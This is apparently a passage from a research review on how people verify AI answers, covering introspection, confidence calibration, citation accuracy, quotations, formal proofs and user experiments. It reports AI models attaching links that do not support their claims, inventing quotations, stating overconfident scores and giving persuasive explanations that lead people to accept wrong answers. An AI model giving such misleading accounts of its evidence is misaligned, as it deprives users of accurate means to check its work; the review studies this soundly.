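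Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 openly available models without any special training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probability a model gave each sentence with its reply when asked which one was better English. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. The replies did not match the model's own probabilities better, either in this experiment or in a second one on predicting the next word.

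Song and colleagues suggest that the earlier result may reflect differences between the models, since a model is always most similar to itself. The result may also depend on the special training. They accept that larger commercial models might do better, and knowledge of grammar is only one thing a model could report on.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, directly changed the internal states of the company's Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. For example, he recorded the pattern of activations that distinguished text in capital letters and added it to a model's activations. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time.

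In another experiment, which bears more directly on Sarkar's premise, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. But when he had also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations before that reply, the model described the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the visible text, which is evidence against the claim that a model can never draw on such information. However, Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the other details they report, and the officer has no way to tell which details are invented.

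Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested in *Introspective Coupling* whether training can make explanations more faithful. They recorded how a small model, Qwen3-8B, changed its answers when they removed a cue from the question, such as "Hint: A". They then trained the model to state whether removing the cue would change its answer. The training also changed the model slightly, so some training examples no longer described its behaviour correctly.

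On test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. These are not accuracy rates for all test questions. The effect also required a second training objective that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

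A model trained this way on company reports might give the officer the explanation, "Without the summary on page 2, my answer would be different." She could test that by removing the page and asking again. But even if the explanation were true, she would learn only what influenced the answer, as she would from a highlight. Li notes that an explanation requested from an ordinary model, without such training, is not guaranteed to be faithful.

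### How explanations affect people's judgement

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict how it would answer an altered version of the question. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

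The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be due to chance. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from considering each question a second time. The experiment could not rule this out because it had no group that did so without an explanation. Even so, predicting the model's answers should be an easy test for an explanation of how the model works, because the volunteers did not have to judge whether those answers were right.

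Explanations helped volunteers predict GPT-4's answer to an altered question when they stated a rule that also applied to that question. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger because its explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

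Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. With explanations, a weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. A designer who tested explanations only on language models could greatly overestimate how much they help people.

Earlier work found a similar problem when people had to decide whether to accept an answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

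In the officer's calculation, such an explanation lowers both *d* and *f*, because she rejects fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Suppose it raises her acceptance of each by 5 percentage points. If the assistant gets 85 in 100 answers right, she accepts 0.75 more wrong answers per 100, which loses her 75 minutes, and 4.25 more right ones, which saves her 255 minutes of needless work. She gains time overall, but she would lose time if the assistant were right less than 62.5 per cent of the time.

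A more recent experiment separated the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0 per cent of a set of difficult questions right on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing explanations. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanations did not improve their accuracy.

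### How to measure calibration

A confidence score is easier to test than an account of the reasoning, because researchers can compare it with results. Scores are calibrated if, for every value, the share of right answers equals the score, so that 80 per cent of the answers marked "80 per cent" are right. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *N* answers into groups with similar scores and calculate

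Σ (*n*/*N*) × |average score − share right|,

where *n* is the number of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups.

The Brier score is the average of (*s* − *y*)², where *s* is the score as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when the scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones at all and 1 when they separate them perfectly.

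Suppose the officer's 100 answers fall into three groups, with 57 of 60 right in the first, 24 of 30 in the second, and 4 of 10 in the third. The table compares three ways of scoring them.

| Scores on the three groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 85%, 85% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 95%, 80%, 40% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 99%, 95%, 85% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The first row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her choose which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that this can happen. The third row is overconfident but puts the groups in the right order. A designer with a record of past results can correct its scores by replacing each one with the share of answers at that score that turned out right, but no such correction can make the first row useful.

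### Calibration of recent models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, while their accuracy averaged 79 per cent. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

This pattern was especially clear in one task, where models estimated a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the chance that the estimate was within a given number of years. The stated chance averaged 34.2 per cent for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 9.6 per cent, and 80.5 per cent for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92.0 per cent. Reasoning models did better, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the true chance, compared with 0.48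 for the other models.

These results also show that a correction based on past results for one kind of question can be wrong for another. A correction worked out on easy questions will raise the scores, but scores on hard questions need to be lowered, so the designer needs separate corrections for different kinds of question. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises against presenting stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task and setting.

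ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them designed to be unanswerable. The best Brier score was 0.103, shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and one human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25 per cent.

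That baseline can mislead, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that got half the questions right and always stated 50 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clear evidence of poor calibration, whereas a score between 0.1875 and 0.25 would not be.

Small models can be even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output confidence ratings close to the maximum over 90 per cent of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. Probabilities from the model's internal calculations separate right answers from wrong ones better, but many commercial systems do not give developers access to them.

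*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, on a much harder task. The model chose unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. Its estimates averaged 61.7 per cent on the 87 problems that proved suitable, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10.3 per cent.

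The model's estimates were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The model also made its estimates before attempting the problems, whereas the officer wants to know whether an answer she already has is correct.

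### Using a score to decide what to check

With a calibrated score, the officer can use each answer's probability of error in the checking rule instead of the average error rate. An answer marked 80 per cent has a *q* of 20 per cent. She can then use the earlier costs and detection rates to work out a different policy for each of the three groups.

| Score | Answers | Wrong answers | Best policy | Minutes saved |
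|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 3 | Accept | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 | Aided check | 270 |
| 40% | 10 | 6 | Full check | 420 |

This policy saves her 690 minutes in all. If she knew only that the assistant was right 85 per cent of the time, her best policy would be to do an aided check of every answer, which would save 600 minutes. The scores let her spend 240 minutes on checking instead of 300 and catch slightly more wrong answers.

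If the screen showed the overconfident scores of 99, 95 and 85 per cent and she believed them, she would do an aided check on the last ten answers and accept the rest. That would save her only 330 minutes, even though these scores rank the answers as well as the corrected ones do. Correcting the scores would save her six more hours.

The calculation assumes that she responds to the scores, but evidence for this is limited. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence. A review of earlier work in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*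 (2025) reports that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on language models. Neither result shows that people spend more time checking the answers most likely to be wrong. For answers below a certain score, a designer could make the choice easier by replacing the number with an instruction, such as "Check this figure on page 23".

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't help the officer tell right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Of the 30 answers marked 80 per cent, 24 are right and 6 are wrong. She has to compare each answer with something outside the assistant, such as the figures on the page, to find the six wrong ones.

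## Showing evidence that the answer is right

The officer needs extrospective evidence to find the six wrong answers among the 30 marked 80 per cent. The table lists the main forms of this evidence, starting with the least conclusive.

| Form of evidence | What it settles | What the officer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the report | Which document to look in | Almost everything, including where the figure is |
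| Quoted passage with its page number | Which words are supposed to support the answer | Whether the quotation is genuine and supports the answer, whether the source is reliable, and whether anything elsewhere contradicts it |
| Separate steps | How the answer is supposed to follow from the figures | Whether each step is right and whether one is missing |
| A test she can run | Whether a calculation or program gives the expected result in the cases tested | Whether the expected result is right, and what happens in other cases |
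| Formal proof | That an exactly worded statement follows from its assumptions | Whether that statement says what the answer claims |

More conclusive forms of evidence are available for fewer questions. An assistant can attach a link to nearly any answer, but nobody can formally prove that a company cut its leakage.

### Links

A link saves the officer from having to find the report, but she still has to find the figure in it. She may also mistake the presence of a link for confirmation.

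Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how often working links in AI-written reports support the claims they are cited for. They gave 14 language models 130 research questions and had them search the web and write reports with links. Software matched each link to the sentences it was meant to support and opened the page. Another language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts. The table shows results for five of the models.

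| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

With GPT-5.4, about 52 in 100 claims lacked support on the cited page, but only about 6 in 100 pages were off topic. A reader who only checked whether each page was on topic would therefore have caught at most 12 per cent of the unsupported claims.

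More searching made the citations worse. When the maximum number of searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader would have had no obvious sign of the decline.

A claim marked as unsupported can still be true, because the judging model also used that label when the page did not mention the fact. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without links, which may have lowered the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other tests with higher figures. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with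 web search. In the other, the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. Because the results depend so much on the questions, the scoring and the model, a designer should measure how often the assistant's own links support its answers.

### Quotations

A quotation with a page number lets the officer turn straight to the relevant words. She then has four things to check. The first is whether the quotation is genuine, which software can check for her by searching the report for the exact words.

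Elbakian and Carton (2025) used this method in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* to test whether language models can quote accurately. They asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer questions about documents and quote the evidence, for 300 items from each of five collections. The table shows how often a model returned no quotation that appeared in the document.

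| Task | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against scientific abstracts | 0.3% | 0% |
| Identifying personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 0% | 4.3% |
| Answering questions about short texts | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Checking health claims against medical studies | 15.3% | 0.3% |
| Comparing treatments using scientific articles | 40.3% | 25.0% |

The researchers used a variant called GPT-4 Turbo for the last two tasks, which had long documents. They suggest that length may explain the high failure rates for scientific articles, which would also be a concern with a 40-page report. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better. The measure also misses some failures, because a response with one real quotation and two invented ones would pass. A designer should check each quotation separately and withhold any that the software can't find.

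A genuine quotation may not support the answer, but it lets the reader notice when it doesn't. Elbakian and Carton invented an example in which an AI moderator flags a comment for removal because it contains a swear word, which the AI describes as a personal attack. A written explanation repeats that accusation, while the quoted comment shows that the writer used the word to praise a restaurant's barbecue.

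This works only if the quotations include the evidence that exposes the mistake. Elbakian and Carton compared the models' quotations with passages that people had marked as relevant. When GPT-4 answered questions about short texts, it gave 41 wrong answers, and in 26 of them its quotations covered the marked evidence well. A careful reader might have noticed that the model had misread the evidence or been misled by other passages. On the health claims, it gave 55 wrong answers, and in 44 of them its quotations missed much of the marked evidence, so someone who read only the quotations would have judged the answer on incomplete evidence. The study did not test whether readers would actually catch the mistakes.

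The officer must also decide whether the source is reliable. Page 23 is good evidence of what the company published, but the company has an interest in making its leakage look low. A figure from the regulator would be stronger evidence if the regulator had measured leakage itself, but not if it had copied the number from the company. The designer can help by showing who produced each figure and how.

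No quotation can show that nothing else in the report contradicts it. How much this matters depends on the question.

### Why the same kind of highlight can succeed or fail

In Fok and Weld's examples, a highlighted sentence was enough to confirm where Einstein was born but not whether a film review was favourable. The highlight in the review was not enough even though the quotation was genuine and the reviewer is the best authority on their own opinion.

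The reviewer also finds the story acceptable, complains about the characters and ends up disappointed. An AI could quote any of these remarks just as accurately to support a different verdict. Highlighting the final sentence would help more, but the reader would still have to read the surrounding text to know that it was the reviewer's conclusion.

To decide whether a quotation is enough evidence for a type of question, a designer can ask whether another sentence in the source could change the answer. If the officer asks whether the report mentions a burst main, one sentence that mentions it is enough. But if she asks whether the company is making good progress on leakage, the answer depends on many passages, and a few favourable quotations could mislead her. Then the screen should show the strongest evidence on each side and how much of the report the assistant searched.

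### Explanations of sources, grounding and coverage

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether information about an answer's sources and gaps helps people choose between a good answer and a poorer one. The answers came from a retrieval-augmented generation system, which finds relevant documents and writes a response based on them. The researchers made the poorer answers by giving the system no documents or only ones that covered a single aspect of the topic.

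Participants said which answer in each pair they trusted more, then judged the pair again with one of three kinds of explanation. Source attribution listed the passages behind an answer. Factual grounding linked each statement to its passage. Information coverage showed whether the answer dealt with several aspects of the topic or left some out.

The 21 participants, recruited online, made 300 comparisons. They trusted the better answer more in 84 comparisons when they had no explanations, and in 165 when they had them. In 69 cases, they switched from preferring the poorer answer to preferring the better one. Each kind of explanation was used in 100 comparisons, with 27 switches for grounding, 23 for source attribution and 19 for coverage. These differences could easily be due to chance.

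The improvement is large, but people still did not prefer the better answer in 45 per cent of comparisons. Six participants made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result is less certain than one from 300 independent comparisons. No group judged the pairs twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from judging the pairs a second time.

A more important limit for designers is that all the explanations were truthful, and the poorer answers came with plain notices, such as a statement that the answer had "no traceable origin". Participants could choose correctly by reading the notice, without checking any source. An assistant that has made up an answer may instead attach a working link to a page on the right topic, as in the tests by Onweller and colleagues. One participant in the trust experiment favoured an answer because its "quoted sources look authoritative", but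 a genuine quotation that did not support the claim would look just as authoritative.

The experiment suggests that people respond to a clear statement about missing evidence. A designer could have software compare each sentence of an answer with the report and add the notice "No supporting passage found" to any sentence the report doesn't support. The software would need to be accurate, since a false notice could lead the officer to reject a correct answer. Some participants dismissed sources altogether when they thought a question was a matter of opinion, so the notices would probably help most with factual questions.

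### Steps that can each be checked

When an answer depends on several facts or calculations, the assistant can show each step separately. For the leakage figure, it would show the two numbers from the report, the subtraction and the division. The officer can then check each step without redoing the whole task. She may still miss an omitted step, such as confirming that both numbers measure the same thing.

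Dividing an answer into more steps also creates more chances for false alarms. If the officer wrongly objects to 1 per cent of sound steps, she will object to something in about 18 per cent of correct 20-step solutions (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If she reads fewer steps, she will raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. If one step in 20 is faulty and she reads five at random, she will see the faulty step only a quarter of the time.

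*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes training a model to make its solutions to school mathematics problems easier for a weaker model to judge correctly. People with limited time also became better at judging the solutions, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right.

OpenAI's more recent mathematical work has been hard for people to check. In September 2026, the company announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but found it very hard to read. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the paper "is not written for humans."

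Other researchers have changed how a model presents its steps without retraining it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instructed a model to divide each solution into self-contained steps and label each step's goal, assumptions and result. Users could click on a statement to see which earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could comment on that step, and the model would rewrite the solution from there.

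Schröppel compared these user-centred solutions with standard step-by-step ones in an online experiment. The experiment recruited 122 people and kept 80 after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text. Each person judged four solutions to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong, all written by Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | User-centred steps (37 people) | Standard steps (43 people) |
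|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 | 24 |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |
| Rated ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Rated usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |

People found the user-centred steps easier to use and more useful, but were no better at judging or correcting solutions with them. The differences were not statistically significant, and both favoured the standard steps. Neither group judged much more accurately than someone who accepted every solution, who would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Nearly two thirds of the people with user-centred steps recognised neither mistake.

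The user-centred solutions were about three times as long because each step repeated the context it needed. Schröppel suggests this may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure. The model also wrote the solutions separately for each format, so one group may have had mistakes that were harder to spot. The experiment gives designers little reason to expect that dividing an answer into steps will be enough. Shorter steps with the original figures beside them might work better, but the experiment did not test them.

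### Tests that can be run

People can test some answers by using them. Suppose the officer asks the assistant for a spreadsheet formula that calculates the percentage by which each water company in the region has reduced its leakage. She can try it on a fall from 200 to 150 megalitres, which she knows is 25 per cent. If the formula wrongly divides by the later figure, it will give 33 per cent, and she will see the mistake without having to understand the formula.

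Testing the formula on a company whose leakage did not change would not show whether it is right, because the right and wrong formulas would both give zero. If the assistant writes both the formula and the test, it may make the same mistake in each. It might state that the test should give 33 per cent, and the wrong formula would pass. The officer should therefore supply the expected result herself or take it from an independent source.

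Passing several tests is stronger evidence, but it does not show that the answer is right in every case. Suppose a program gives the wrong result for 5 per cent of inputs. If the officer tries 20 inputs at random, she has about a 36 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). She would need 59 tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. She can often do better by choosing unusual cases, such as a company with a missing figure or one whose leakage increased.

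Tests like these are most common in programming. Schröppel notes that compilers and interpreters, which translate and run code, have helped correct language models' mistakes there, but that most other fields have no such tools. The officer can test a formula, but to test the claim that leakage fell by 12 per cent, she would have to measure the leaks.

### Formal proofs

In mathematics, a formal proof is a certificate that a computer can check completely. The author writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The reader still has to read the statement, but not the proof, however long it is.

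Readers check the statement by comparing it with the claim in ordinary language. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the technology company noze's analysis of an earlier set of results, warns that a mistranslation can produce "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, if the translation includes two assumptions that contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Readers also need to know whether the proof relies on extra unproved assumptions or contains the word "sorry", which Lean uses to mark a missing part, but software can search for both.

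On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, a reader has to check the written argument. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. It also revised 14 others. A formal proof protects readers well against this kind of error, because Lean would reject a step that a wrong sign made invalid.

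Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof of the earlier Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the mismatch came to light only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI confirmed it. The Lean proof still establishes the result if the formal statement is correct, but mathematicians who want to use the written argument can't rely on Lean to have checked it.

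Hansen also argues that no computer program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so faithful automatic translation is impossible in general. He ranks the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no program can solve in every case. But this result is about all possible texts, so a mathematician may still be able to confirm that one particular statement has been translated correctly.

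People also disputed whether the Navier–Stokes proof answered the question they cared about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett describes the proof as apparently eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can check whether a statement is proved, but it can't settle whether that was the right statement to prove.

Producing a formal proof also takes work, although a computer may do most of it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint. The work grows when Lean's library of existing proofs lacks a result that the argument needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a known theorem, which the Lean version had to prove from first principles.

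## Experiments that compare kinds of evidence

A designer choosing whether to show the officer a quoted passage, a written explanation or both needs to know which helps her most. Experiments that test one kind of evidence against none can't show this, because they differ in their tasks, participants and AI mistakes. Five experiments since 2023 have compared different kinds of evidence, or different forms of the same kind, on a single task. Most compare source material with text that a language model wrote about its answer.

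### Passages or a written explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Some saw passages from a search tool, and others saw a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false. People with explanations were about as accurate as people with passages and took less time, but they tended to believe wrong explanations.

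The researchers then had the model argue both for and against the claim. People who saw both arguments were less easily misled, but not clearly more accurate than people who saw passages. Showing passages and an explanation together was no better than showing passages alone. Models have improved a lot since 2023, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier for its search tool, made a similar comparison with a task much closer to the officer's. Each of 162 people checked 15 answers to questions about three science news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article. The other two could not, and saw either three paragraphs from it or a language model's explanation.

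People with the article took an average of 46 seconds per correctly judged answer, compared with 33 for people with passages and 25 for people with explanations. The three groups judged 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 per cent of the answers correctly, and these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

The groups made very different mistakes, however. Irons and colleagues show the detection of wrong answers only in a chart, but their other figures are enough to estimate it. Let *A* be the share of answers that people judged correctly, *C* the share they accepted, and *q* the error rate. The share of wrong answers they accepted is then

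1/2 + (*C* − *A*)/(2*q*).

People given the article accepted 71.5 per cent of all answers, those given passages accepted 64.7 per cent and those given explanations accepted 86.5 per cent. The formula implies that they accepted about 26, 19 and 60 per cent of the wrong answers respectively. The explanation group was significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups (*p* < 0.001). All three groups were about equally confident, averaging 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5.

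The table shows what this means for one person checking 15 answers.

| Evidence | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Three passages | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Written explanation | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

If accepting a wrong answer wasted 100 minutes and rejecting a correct one wasted 60, as in the officer's example, these mistakes would waste about 176 minutes with the article, 187 with passages and 280 with explanations. Compared with the article, the explanations would save about 5 minutes of checking but waste about 104 more through mistakes.

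People with passages may have rejected so many right answers because of how the researchers produced the passages. A search program picked the three paragraphs that shared the most significant words with the answer and the question. For one article about a study in Scotland, the wrong answer was "Alberta, Canada", and no choice of paragraphs was likely to support that. But a right answer that summarised the whole article might depend on five paragraphs, and the reader saw only three. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when they could not fully check it. Irrelevant background had a similar effect in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

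The explanations had a different problem, because the researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those objections. Participants had reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion, although it was usually closer to a defence of the answer. They might have been more suspicious of an explanation presented as the assistant's own.

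### Lists and summaries

Irons and colleagues also looked separately at short answers, such as a location, and at longer ones that listed threats to an animal or summarised the findings. They had not planned this analysis as a main test. For short answers, the kind of evidence made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations (*p* = 0.02). They were also more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly (*p* = 0.08).

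A list is harder to check because one wrong item makes it wrong, and each item may come from a different part of the source. An explanation can discuss the list as a whole in a few fluent sentences, and a reader without the source can't tell what it leaves out. The officer's figure of 12 per cent combines two numbers from different pages, although it looks like a short answer. Passages chosen to match "12 per cent" might include a summary on page 2 but neither number.

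The articles were short enough for people to check an answer against the full text in less than a minute. With a 40-page report, passages would save more time, but three passages would cover a much smaller share of the text, so the result doesn't show how accurate people would be with long reports. The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the evidence, so their figures, including the 81 per cent of wrong answers caught with passages, apply only to people who looked at the evidence.

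### Sources that people can open

Besides observing ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency.

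The sources helped, although *Show me the evidence* reports that participants opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. If sources could help only when opened, acceptance of wrong answers could fall by at most about 28 percentage points, even if everyone who opened one noticed the mistake. The links may also have made people who didn't open them think more carefully.

Kim and colleagues chose sources that contained correct information, so participants who opened one could discover that an answer was wrong. Onweller and colleagues found that an assistant's own links often fail to support its answers, so those links would probably be less helpful.

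The finding about inconsistencies is harder to apply, since nobody would put contradictions into an explanation on purpose. But it gives designers a reason to leave existing ones in. If software rewrites a confused explanation as a tidy paragraph, the reader loses a warning that the explanation may be wrong. A wrong explanation can also be consistent, in which case the reader gets no such warning.

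*Show me the evidence* made sources easier to reach. Its 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and could open two documents for each claim in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, a second also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

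Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Putting the documents on the same screen may explain much of the difference from the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the explanations here referred to the documents by number, and checking facts may have felt more serious than answering general questions.

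People who saw explanations were less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83 per cent did so, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55 per cent of those who saw explanations of the certainty. Yet the three groups used wrong verdicts at similar rates (35.5, 39.5 and 32.1 per cent respectively). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that contains a later version of the same study, reports that the differences between these three rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.307).

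The explanations may still have done harm. If every decision is treated as independent, explaining the verdict could have changed how often people used wrong verdicts by anywhere from 4 percentage points less to 12 more. The true range is wider because each person made several decisions. The result does rule out an effect as large as the one in the experiment with science articles, where people with explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article.

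Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't measure how much the documents helped. The thesis also reports that people followed the AI less often when they said they had used the documents. Reading them may have changed people's minds, but people who already doubted a verdict may also have been more likely to consult them.

The experiment gave a clearer result about confidence scores. The researchers chose claims so that high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones, which meant that the certainty gave participants no information about whether a verdict was correct. For example, the AI correctly rejected a claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build, but with only 31 per cent certainty. Although participants had access to the documents, they used 62.6 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5 per cent of those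 with low certainty.

Some participants also complained that the documents were hard to trust without the names of their sources, which the researchers had removed to avoid favouring familiar publishers. Several treated statistics as a sign of reliability instead. The officer may do the same, since nearly every sentence about leakage in a company report contains a number.

### Users who cannot check the answer

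In the last two experiments, people could look something up. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied what happens when they can't. The participants had finished secondary school, and they judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

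The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments, so only the trace came from the process that produced the answer.

People who saw arguments for and against the answer judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly, and people who saw full traces did almost exactly as well. People who saw only the answer judged about 53 per cent correctly. Accepting every answer would have been right 50 per cent of the time, so the best groups made only about ten more correct judgements per hundred than that.

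Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments on both sides were the only form of explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw both arguments accepted 7.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 7.3 points fewer of the wrong ones. These differences fit this conclusion, but neither was significant on its own (*p* = 0.112 and 0.156).

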